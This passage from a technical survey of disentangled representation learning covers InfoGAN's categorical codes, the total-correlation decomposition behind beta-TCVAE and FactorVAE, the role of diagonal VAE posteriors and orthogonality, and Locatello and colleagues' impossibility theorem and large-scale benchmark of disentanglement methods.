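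The reward explains why the generator uses the code, but not why the ten values came to represent the ten digits. Any division of the pictures into ten equally common and recognisable groups, such as ten degrees of slant, would also give a reward of 2.30 nats. The categorical code presumably came to represent digit type because both change abruptly, while the continuous codes could represent gradual changes.

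### Class beside style

InfoGAN treats class as one variable among several. The code that tilts a 2 also tilts a 7, so three variables cover digit type, tilt and width for all ten digits. A network can instead reserve separate units for each class. If it also stored style in those units, it would need twenty units for tilt and width, two per digit, and the unit for the tilt of 7s would respond to both class and tilt. That unit would fail the test of modularity, which InfoGAN's tilt code passes if it works as intended.

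The contrast is less sharp for individual inputs and outputs. The categorical code occupies ten inputs of the generator and ten outputs of $Q$, one for each category, and each is specific to one digit when the categories match the digits. They count as one variable because exactly one category applies at a time. An ordinary classifier has the same kind of output layer but no style variables alongside it.

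Some styles apply only to certain classes. For example, only sevens have an optional middle stroke. *Discond-VAE* (2020) therefore separates continuous factors that all classes share from those that belong to a single class.

### Reward and penalty

Kim and Mnih cited InfoGAN's reward as a reason to doubt that disentangling requires beta-VAE's penalty. They also pointed out that the two objectives refer to different quantities. Beta-VAE penalizes the information between real pictures and the codes its encoder assigns to them, whereas InfoGAN rewards the information between codes drawn from a fixed distribution and the pictures generated from them.

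The conflict is smaller than it looks because a VAE's code must hold enough information to rebuild the whole picture, whereas InfoGAN generates a picture from its code and then recovers the code from the picture, leaving all other detail to the noise. InfoGAN's categorical code also can't carry more than 2.30 nats, because it has only ten values.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *IB-GAN* that InfoGAN still needs an explicit limit, and combined one with InfoGAN's reward. They placed a noisy layer between the input and the rest of the generator, and added a beta-weighted penalty on the information passing through it. In a comparison on dSprites in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019), IB-GAN scored 0.80 and InfoGAN 0.59 by Kim and Mnih's metric.

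Lin and colleagues also observed that a fully entangled code can be as informative as one likes. For example, suppose a generator has two binary codes and assigns a different one of the four pictures to each combination of their values. All 24 possible assignments give the full 2 bits, but in only eight of them one code controls the animal and the other controls the position. In the other sixteen, one code stores the parity of the two factors, as in the parity code.

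To fix this, they generated pairs of pictures that share the value of one code and trained another network to identify that code. The generator gets an extra reward when this network succeeds, which pushes each code towards a distinct visible effect. The score on dSprites rose to 0.88, but their modified implementation of InfoGAN already reached 0.82 without the extra reward, about as high as FactorVAE. Much of InfoGAN's poor reputation for disentangling therefore seems to come from earlier implementations.

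### When the categories are not classes

The designer has to choose the number of categories, and a wrong choice changes what the other variables encode. When Kim and Mnih gave InfoGAN only two categories for MNIST, information about the digit moved into the continuous codes and the noise. With twenty categories, the continuous codes still held some digit information. Adding a third continuous code also moved digit information out of the categorical code.

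Even with the original settings, the result was unreliable. In five randomly chosen runs, Kim and Mnih found categories that produced overlapping sets of digits, and continuous codes that changed the digit. However, *HSIC-InfoGAN* (2022), which tests a variant without the auxiliary network, reports that the original method separated the digits well.

On other datasets, the categories InfoGAN finds are more clearly not classes. Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN with ten categorical codes on photographs of celebrities, and one code captured the angle of the head, a continuous factor, in discrete steps. On dSprites, Kim and Mnih used a three-valued code for the three shapes and four continuous codes for the other factors. The network learned only scale properly, and the code meant for shape roughly encoded position.

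Training was also unstable. In all of Kim and Mnih's MNIST runs, the discriminator eventually classified every picture as real, so they had to stop training before that point. A slower learning rate only delayed the failure. A version based on the Wasserstein distance, a different way to compare real and generated pictures, fixed the instability but not the mixing of digit and style.

InfoGAN also assumes that all categories are equally common. Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Elastic-InfoGAN*, tested what happens when they aren't. They measured the agreement between categories and true classes with normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1:

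| Method | Unbalanced MNIST | Unbalanced 3D cars |
|---|---|---|
| JointVAE | 0.704 | 0.458 |
| InfoGAN, equal frequencies | 0.777 | 0.499 |
| InfoGAN, true frequencies | 0.783 | 0.451 |
| InfoGAN, true frequencies and contrastive term | 0.801 | 0.784 |
| Elastic-InfoGAN | 0.889 | 0.850 |

Supplying the true class frequencies hardly helped. The large gain on cars came from the contrastive term. This term trains the auxiliary network to give similar features to two versions of the same picture, such as a car and its mirror image, and different features to different pictures. Without it, the network sometimes grouped cars by pose. Elastic-InfoGAN also uses this term and learns the class frequencies during training.

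The contrastive term needs no labels, but someone must decide which changes preserve an object's identity. Mirroring, for example, would be the wrong choice for a task that sorts cars by the direction they face. Ojha and colleagues accept that grouping by rotation is also a valid way to divide unlabelled pictures. Human classes are one of many possible divisions, so the researchers had to steer the network towards them.

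### Discrete codes in later work

Moving the categorical code into a VAE creates a difficulty that InfoGAN avoids. InfoGAN draws the category before the generator runs, so training never has to follow gradients back through that draw. In a VAE the encoder chooses the category, and a choice among separate values has no useful gradient. JointVAE replaces it with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax distribution. If the encoder gives category $k$ the probability $\alpha_k$, and $g_k$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, then

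$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log \alpha_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}$$

At a low temperature $\tau$, one $y_k$ is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, as in a real choice. In Dupont's full objective, the separate capacities of the continuous part $z$ and the discrete part $c$ appear as the targets $C_z$ and $C_c$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z,c)] - \gamma\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)) - C_z\big| - \gamma\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)) - C_c\big|$$

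The discrete target stops rising at the maximum information the categories can carry, which is again 2.30 nats for ten categories. On MNIST, the network encoded digit type first, then angle and width. Dupont found JointVAE more stable to train than InfoGAN. In his comparison, InfoGAN also left width and stroke thickness entangled.

JointVAE has some of the same limits. On celebrity photographs, its ten categories came to represent ten facial identities, and with more than a hundred categories, some began to encode the angle of the face. Results also vary between runs. *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement* reports an average digit accuracy of 78.3% for JointVAE in its better configuration, with a best run of 92.8%. The paper's own method, which searches for the best category outside the encoder, averaged 84.2%, with a best run of 97.3% in any configuration.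 InfoGAN's 95% is closer to the best of these runs than to the averages.

Later models give discrete variables other roles. *Disentanglement of Sources in a Multi-Stream Variational Autoencoder* (2025) uses discrete variables to represent which sources are present in a signal and continuous variables to represent each source's properties. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026), all latent variables are discrete and a causal graph connects them. The paper's examples include skills that a student has or has not mastered and diseases that produce symptoms.

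## Splitting the VAE objective to find the source of disentanglement

Beta-VAE multiplies its whole divergence penalty by one number. The section on beta-VAE split that penalty into information and distance from the prior, but the distance still combines how far the latent variables depend on each other with how far each one strays from its own bell curve. Ricky Chen and colleagues (not Xi Chen, who led the work on InfoGAN) separated these two in 2018. They concluded that dependence between latent variables, measured by total correlation, is the part that matters, and that beta-VAE works because it penalises this dependence. Later work found that this can't be the whole explanation, because some models trained under the same pressure still mix the factors.

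### Three terms from one penalty

Number the $N$ training pictures, and treat the number $n$ as a random variable with $p(n) = 1/N$. Let $q(z \mid n)$ be the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to picture $n$, and $q(z)$ the average of these distributions over the dataset. The averaged penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(n)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid n)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q(z,n)}\big[\log q(z \mid n) - \log p(z)\big]$$

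Now add and subtract $\log q(z)$, and do the same with $\log \prod_j q(z_j)$, where $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of a single latent variable. The total stays the same, and the logarithms regroup into three ratios:

$$= \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid n)}{q(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\prod_j q(z_j)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first ratio by $p(n)$ turns it into $q(z,n)$ over $q(z)\,p(n)$, and its average is then a mutual information. The second average is already a KL divergence. In the third, the prior is also a product, so the logarithm becomes a sum with one term per latent variable, and each term depends on that variable alone. The result is

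$$= \underbrace{I(z;n)}_{\text{index-code information}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{dimension-wise divergence}}$$

The derivation is exact and assumes only that the prior factorises. Index-code information is high when a training image can be identified from its code. The dimension-wise term grows as a latent variable's distribution over the whole dataset moves away from its prior.

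In the world of four pictures, the mixed code has a total correlation of 1 bit and the separate and parity codes have 0, so a penalty on total correlation affects only the mixed code.

### Raising one weight

Beta-VAE raises the weight on all three terms together, including the information that good reconstructions need. Chen and colleagues gave each term its own weight:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \alpha\, I(z;n) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) - \gamma \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

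Their method, beta-TCVAE, keeps $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and raises only $\beta$. They also tried $\alpha = 0$, which removes the penalty on information, and a learned prior, which makes the third term matter less. Neither changed the results much.

The difficulty is computing $q(z)$, which requires every picture in the dataset for every code. A small random batch would usually miss the one picture that a code came from, and that picture contributes most of the density at that point. Beta-TCVAE therefore makes sure to include it. For a batch of $M$ pictures, with $z(n_i)$ drawn from the curve of picture $n_i$,

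$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\log q(z)] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\log \sum_{j=1}^{M} q\big(z(n_i) \mid n_j\big) - \log(NM)\Big]$$

The same calculation for one latent variable at a time gives the terms $\log q(z_j)$. Subtracting their sum from $\log q(z)$ and averaging gives the total correlation. The estimate is biased downwards, so Chen and colleagues used large batches, though smaller ones also worked on images of faces. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the source picture a weight of $1/N$ and divides the remaining weight equally among the rest of the batch. This makes the estimate of $q(z)$ itself unbiased, and it varies less than an earlier unbiased estimate.

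FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih developed independently, adds the same penalty to the ordinary VAE objective but estimates it with a second network. Drawing a code from $q(z)$ is easy: pick a picture and encode it. To imitate the product of the separate distributions, FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each latent variable across the batch, so that the first number in a code may come from one picture and the second from another. A discriminator $D$ then learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and its output gives the estimate

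$$\text{total correlation} \approx \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log \frac{D(z)}{1 - D(z)}\right]$$

If the latent variables are independent, shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Adversarial training is easier here than in a GAN because the discriminator compares codes of perhaps ten numbers rather than images of thousands of pixels, and batches of 64 were large enough for stable training. Xiao and Wang (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation*, note that the discriminator's estimate of total correlation is consistently too low, although its gradients still push the code towards independence.

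Kim and Mnih were more cautious about what the penalty achieves. They called low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, because a code that ignores the image also has low total correlation.

### The mutual information gap

To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues proposed a score that needs no classifier, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each known factor $v_k$, one finds the latent variable with the most information about it, $z_{j^{(k)}}$, and subtracts the information held by the runner-up:

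$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j \neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big)$$

Dividing by the entropy of the factor keeps the score between 0 and 1. The separate code scores 1. The mixed code scores 0, because its two units carry equal information about each factor. The parity code scores ½, the average of 1 for the animal, which only its first unit encodes, and 0 for the position, about which neither unit alone carries any information.

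MIG is stricter than the 2017 score. The two scores' rankings of 200 beta-VAEs differed most for a model that ranked above 75% of the others by the 2017 score but above only 26% by MIG. This model had two latent variables for rotation that turned the shape in opposite directions, and its position variables were not aligned with the axes.

But MIG tests compactness much more than modularity. Suppose one unit takes the values 0 to 3 on the four pictures and the other is constant. The first unit then has all the information about both factors and the second has none, so the code gets a perfect MIG of 1 even though one unit encodes both factors. MIG also underrates codes for factors with redundant values, such as the rotation of a square.

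### What the penalty achieved

On dSprites and on rendered 3D faces, beta-TCVAE reached higher MIG than beta-VAE for the same loss in the quality of the generative model. Its median over many runs was the highest of the methods tested, although the lower half of its runs could still be poor. The best single runs on dSprites were close, at 0.53 for beta-TCVAE and 0.50 for beta-VAE, so the gain was mostly a higher chance of a good run.

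Chen and colleagues also plotted total correlation against MIG for different values of $\beta$, and found a strong negative relation for beta-TCVAE and a weaker one for beta-VAE. Each point averages 40 runs, so the plot links the two quantities across settings but doesn't show that, within a setting, runs with lower total correlation are more disentangled. In traversals on chairs, beta-TCVAE captured two properties that beta-VAE had missed, the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs.

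The advantage of penalising total correlation depends on the data. In Xiao and Wang's comparison, the dSprites scores on Kim and Mnih's metric were 0.61 for beta-VAE, 0.74 for FactorVAE and 0.76 for beta-TCVAE. The penalty made no clear difference on rendered cars, where the three scored 0.92, 0.93 and 0.91, or on 3DShapes, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes with six factors, where they scored 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94.

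The experiments with dependent factors are harder to square with the theory. Chen and colleagues took the rendered faces, fixed everything but the two angles of the head, and sampled the angles in four ways:

- A: uniform and independent.
- B: independent, but with some angles more common than others.
- C: uncorrelated but dependent.
- D: correlated.

Every combination of angles still occurred, and the most common was four times as likely as the rarest. Biased sampling made a disentangled result less likely, but some runs in each of the four cases still achieved one. Beta-TCVAE did better than beta-VAE and InfoGAN throughout.

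In case D, a code that copies the true angles has a positive total correlation, so the penalty works against it. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves more generally that if the true factors are correlated and the prior factorises, a disentangled code can never reach the best likelihood, while an entangled one can. The runs that succeeded in case D suggest that something other than independence kept the axes aligned with the true angles.

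### The diagonal posterior

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) starts from a symmetry in the VAE objective. If a trained encoder is changed to apply the same rotation to every code, and the decoder to undo it, the reconstructions stay the same. The divergence from the standard Gaussian prior also stays the same, because that prior is rotationally symmetric, provided the encoder may output Gaussians with correlated dimensions. The evidence lower bound is therefore equal for a code with one factor per unit and a rotated mixture of those factors. Total correlation is also equal for the two if the codes follow the prior exactly.

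The usual encoder can't output tilted curves because it gives each latent variable its own variance and no covariance with the others, an arrangement called a diagonal posterior. This breaks the symmetry, but engineers presumably chose it for convenience, hence the "accident" in the title.

A small linear decoder demonstrates how. It turns two latent variables into three pixels:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y)$$

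The encoder's noise passes through the decoder and causes an average squared error of $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$, where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the columns $(4,-3,5)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. The divergence penalty depends on the logarithms of the variances, so a given penalty fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. The error is smallest, at about 24.5 times this product, when the encoder adds less noise to $x$, which affects the output more, and more noise to $y$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match changes the squared column lengths to 30.5 and 22.5. Neither variable can then take much more noise than the other, and the minimum error rises to about 52.4 times the same product.

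Choosing the best variances leaves only the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code does not change the area spanned by the columns, and for a given area, the product of their lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. For the decoder above, the minimum is about 23.2, so the original axes were nearly ideal.

In a nonlinear decoder, the Jacobian replaces the matrix. Its columns are the directions in which the picture changes when one latent variable moves slightly. Rolínek and colleagues proved that, at every optimum of a simplified VAE objective, these columns are perpendicular at every data point. The simplification assumes that each latent variable is either very precise or ignored, which was a good approximation for over 90% of training on all their datasets. They then gave a beta-VAE an encoder that could output tilted curves. On dSprites, the model's score on an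 adapted version of MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, found the same preference in the evidence lower bound itself. If the decoder $f$ adds almost no noise and the encoder is as good as possible, the bound approaches

$$\log p(x) - \Big(\sum_k \log \Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}\Big\| - \log |\det J_f|\Big)$$

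where $J_f$ is the Jacobian. The bracket again compares the lengths of the columns with the volume they span, and it is zero only if they are perpendicular. In this regime, the true distribution of codes for a picture is itself a small bell curve, and a diagonal posterior can match it only if that curve isn't tilted. The gap between the bound and the likelihood thus acts as a hidden penalty on overlapping effects.

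A plain VAE trained on simple coloured shapes recovered the two position coordinates, size and colour with correlations between 0.93 and 0.996. Reizinger and colleagues left out shape because it is discrete, and rotation because of its symmetries. Their proof also assumes as many latent variables as pixels, and it isn't clear that the low-noise limit describes a beta-VAE with a large $\beta$. Allen's *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) addresses the large-$\beta$ case and derives how the effect depends on $\beta$. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) treats the constraint as a severe restriction on the decoder rather than a benefit, and replaces the diagonal posterior with a more flexible one.

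Perpendicular directions need not match the factors that people would name. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, slightly altered standard datasets, keeping every factor intact but changing how much the pictures varied in each direction. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle, while a non-VAE method did as well as before. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) attributes the VAE methods' successes to pixel distances that happen to track the chosen factors, rather than to the penalty.

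The argument from orthogonality also has a gap, because orthogonality determines the axes only where the columns differ in length. For example, moving a round dot sideways and moving it upwards change the picture by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, but so do the two diagonal movements. Choosing between the two pairs requires a further condition.

### Orthogonal influence as a definition

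Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, supply such a condition and make orthogonality part of what a factor is. Their first requirement is that different factors change the picture in perpendicular directions at every point:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

This condition is weaker than the strictest rule of Matthes and colleagues, under which no pixel may respond to both factors. The products only have to cancel when summed over all pixels, as they do for the sideways and upward movements of the round dot. A further technical requirement is that any interaction between the factors must already appear when they vary one at a time.

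The second requirement is that every combination of factor values must be possible. The factors may still be correlated. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain has high values of both. Simon and colleagues illustrate why this requirement is needed with a ball on a field. The ball's position can be described by two coordinates along the sides, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions meet the first requirement, but on a rectangular field the greatest possible distance depends on the angle, so only the coordinates along the sides meet the second.

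Under these two requirements, they proved that the factors are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to their order and a rescaling of each. The proof compares two models that fit the same data. If all combinations of factor values are possible, the factors fill a box, and the map from one model's box to the other's must send faces to faces. This fixes the axes along the edges, and the technical clause extends the result to the interior. A similar theorem holds for independent factors if at most one of them is Gaussian.

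This result is compatible with the theorem that disentangling without labels is impossible, though Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge, because the theorem concerns models with no such restrictions on how factors affect the data. The result also requires factors that vary smoothly, so it doesn't cover object class, which is discrete.

### Same pressure, different result

Normalizing flows offer a direct test of the total-correlation account. A flow is an invertible network that turns data into codes with a simple prior, and since nothing is lost on the way, its likelihood can be computed exactly. Apart from a constant, its average training loss is the divergence of $q(z)$ from the prior, which splits into two familiar terms:

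$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

So a flow minimises total correlation as directly as any VAE does. It has no diagonal posterior, though, and ordinary flows don't disentangle.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 flows on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors, half of them with an added penalty on non-perpendicular columns. All fitted the data about equally well. With six independent factors, the ordinary flows had an average MIG of 0.08 and the penalised flows 0.61, compared with 0.20 for a VAE and 0.33 for beta-TCVAE. Results were about as good when the factors were dependent. With nine factors, more runs got stuck in solutions where the code folded over itself. An extra term that kept the edges of the data in place reduced this problem but requires some knowledge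 of the factors' ranges.

They also ran the test in the other direction, replacing the diagonal posterior of a beta-VAE with a flow and keeping the architecture and training procedure the same. The more flexible posterior can match the prior better, so if independence were enough, disentanglement should improve. The table gives the average and spread over ten random seeds. DCI is the disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams.

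| Dataset and score | Beta-VAE | FactorVAE | Beta-TCVAE | Beta-VAE with flow posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.253 ± 0.062 | 0.296 ± 0.091 | 0.098 ± 0.031 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.107 ± 0.071 | 0.164 ± 0.065 | 0.178 ± 0.069 | 0.044 ± 0.019 |
| 3DShapes, DCI | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.676 ± 0.085 | 0.654 ± 0.303 | 0.184 ± 0.039 |
| 3DShapes, MIG | 0.228 ± 0.179 | 0.298 ± 0.134 | 0.290 ± 0.241 | 0.062 ± 0.022 |

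Three other scores fell on both datasets. The scores vary widely between seeds, especially for beta-VAE on 3DShapes, and a flow posterior may change other properties besides the orientation of the axes, such as how much information the code holds. But Rolínek's group had seen a similar drop with a much milder change to the posterior, so the effect is probably real.

The same table supports a smaller role for total correlation. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE keep the diagonal posterior but penalise total correlation more heavily. On average they beat beta-VAE in every row, so the penalty seems to help once something else has fixed the axes.

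For now, the orthogonality penalty is practical only on small problems because it requires the full Jacobian at every training step. Simon and colleagues leave a version for images as an open problem.

### Factors that belong in groups

Li and colleagues object to the total-correlation penalty for a different reason, which is that full independence may be the wrong target. They divide the latent variables into groups $z_g$ and penalise only dependence between groups:

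$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{g} q(z_g)\Big)$$

This term equals the total correlation when each group contains one variable. With a single group it is zero, which leaves a plain VAE. Checking only pairs of variables from different groups could miss a dependence that involves three variables at once, as in the parity code.

They tested the idea on 805 pictures of a square in five sizes, positioned so that two triangular regions of the frame were always empty. The square's horizontal and vertical positions therefore depended on each other, while its size was independent of both. Beta-TCVAE, which was constrained to make all its latent variables independent, mixed size with position. The grouped model put position in one group and size in the other, and reproduced the empty regions. On photographs of celebrities, a group of two or three latent variables could represent a range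 of background colours that a single variable reduced to a curve through colour space.

The drawbacks are that single units within a group need not be interpretable and that someone has to choose the number of groups. Li and colleagues accept this, arguing that statistically dependent properties can't be separated anyway. The theorem of Simon and colleagues contradicts that as a general claim, but the theorem applies only when every combination of values is possible. The squares with two empty regions did not meet this condition, but the correlated head angles in the 2018 experiments did, and beta-TCVAE could separate them.

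## Twelve thousand models and a proof that data alone are not enough

Simon and colleagues could identify the factors because they made an assumption about how factors change a picture. Some such assumption is unavoidable. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that independence between factors is not enough to identify a disentangled code, however much unlabelled data one collects. They then trained more than 12,000 models to test how well the usual methods work in practice.

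### The theorem

Take two or more latent variables that are continuous and independent. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ from codes to codes for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet almost everywhere

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every number in the new code then depends on every number in the old one. A decoder that first undoes $f$ and then applies the old decoder produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. Two models can therefore fit the data equally well while their codes are completely entangled with each other. A method that receives only pictures can't distinguish the two models, so any code it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

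The simplest example has two independent latent variables, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $z_1$ set the horizontal position of a dot and $z_2$ its size, and rotate the code by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$. Their covariance is half the difference between the two old variances, which is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The new code therefore matches the prior exactly and has a total correlation of zero. To draw the same pictures from it, the decoder computes $z_1 = (z_1' + z_2')/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (z_2' - z_1')/\sqrt{2}$. Raising $z_1'$ by 1 moves the dot 0.71 units to the right and shrinks it by 0.71, but no one could tell from the pictures or their frequencies that this is the wrong description.

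With other distributions a plain rotation leaves traces. Two uniform variables fill a square, for instance, and rotating them gives a diamond. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) relies on such traces, which is why, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains, Gaussian sources are the exception to its guarantees. A nonlinear map can remove the traces, and the proof shows how:

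1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, using its cumulative distribution $F_i$. The results are uniform.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has that percentile in a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries, such as the 45-degree rotation.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

In one line, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian,

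$$f = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ A \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F.$$

For two uniform variables, converting the code (0.5, 0.9) to Gaussian variables gives (0, 1.28), rotating it gives (−0.91, 0.91), and converting back to uniform variables gives (0.18, 0.82). Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many such maps. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls this construction a "rotated-Gaussian" map.

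### An older result

Little of this was new, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledged. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions unless one limits the functions that may mix the sources. Their 1999 journal article is the usual reference. Their best-known construction takes any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ and gives a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. One such function is the percentile of $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$, which is uniformly distributed for every value of $x_1$. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as a factor if independence were the only criterion. For example, the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph could count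 as one.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the impossibility to a 1952 construction by Darmois and describes the 2018 theorem as a slight variation on it. Locatello and colleagues saw their contribution as constructing an explicit pair of codes that are completely entangled with each other, which connects the older result to disentanglement as Bengio and colleagues use the term.

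### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no method is guaranteed to recover the factors if it assumes only that they are independent and that some function turns them into pictures. A particular method may still succeed on particular data. Locatello and colleagues concluded that success requires restrictions, or "inductive biases", on both the model, so that training settles on one solution, and the data, so that this solution is the right one. One sufficient restriction is that the factors have perpendicular effects on the picture.

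The proof also needs continuous factors. In the world of four pictures, the closest equivalent is the parity code, whose two units are distributed like two fair coins, as the true factors are. That ambiguity depends on the four pictures being equally common. Suppose instead that 30% of the animals are dogs and, independently, 40% are at the right. The four pictures then have frequencies of 42%, 28%, 18% and 12%, which can be arranged as products of two independent two-valued factors in only one way. So the theorem has less bearing on a discrete factor such as class than on position or size.

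### The experiment

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, each a VAE with an added or modified penalty: beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises covariance between latent variables. They trained 12,600 models, running each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven datasets. The datasets were dSprites, 3DShapes, a set of rendered cars, a set of photographed toys, and three harder versions of dSprites, including one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. Every model had the same architecture and ten latent variables, and they fixed the settings before seeing any results. They gave each model six disentanglement scores. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* later added pictures of a real robot arm and a seventh score, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models.

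The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over datasets and metrics. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Good runs at a bad setting often beat bad runs at a good one, and no method consistently scored best. The method still matters, since it explained more than the 22 points that penalty strength added. But a comparison based on a few runs of each method could easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

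Stronger penalties made codes sampled from the encoder less correlated, but the encoder's means, which usually serve as the representation, generally became more correlated. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises covariance between the means directly. Presumably the noise that the encoder adds separately to each latent variable hides some of the dependence between the means.

Most of the scores agreed on dSprites and its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score often disagreed with the rest. *A Sober Look* shows two models trained on 3DShapes whose traversals look about equally good. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower DCI score (0.77 versus 0.94), partly because MIG tests compactness and DCI tests modularity. Rankings also changed when the researchers kept the same formula but estimated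 the relation between units and factors differently, for example with decision trees instead of mutual information. They recommended the DCI formula, ideally with both estimates.

### Choosing a model without labels

This variation is hard to get around by training fifty models and keeping the best, because all the disentanglement scores need labelled factors. The quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and total correlation, had no consistent relation to those scores.

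Locatello and colleagues also tried carrying good settings over from one dataset to another. They picked the method and penalty strength that scored best in one situation, trained with a different seed, and checked how often the result at least matched a randomly chosen model:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

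The right-hand column applies to someone with a new, unlabelled dataset, and the advantage over chance there is small. In the larger study, the lowest figure fell to 52.7%. Even with a good setting, they would still need a way to tell which random seeds had produced good results.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no labels. They run latent traversals, record in a table how much each output feature changes, and summarise how well the table separates the latent variables. They also match latent variables across training runs, since a different variable may encode the same factor each time. They report that their score agrees well with scores that use labels. By the theorem, though, no such score can be right for all data. This one seems to favour codes in which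 different latent variables affect different features, which suits medical measurements better than pictures in which position and size alter the same pixels.

### The benefit for later tasks

People had often argued that a disentangled code should let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each code, and divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. They did tend to give higher accuracy on the dSprites family and to some degree on 3DShapes, but much less or not at all on the cars dataset. The scores may also partly reflect how much information a code holds rather than how well it separates the factors.

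This is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because few of the models were well disentangled and the task didn't depend much on how a code arranges its information. *A Sober Look* cites other work in which the arrangement did matter, including studies of abstract visual reasoning, where disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed.

### What a hundred labels change

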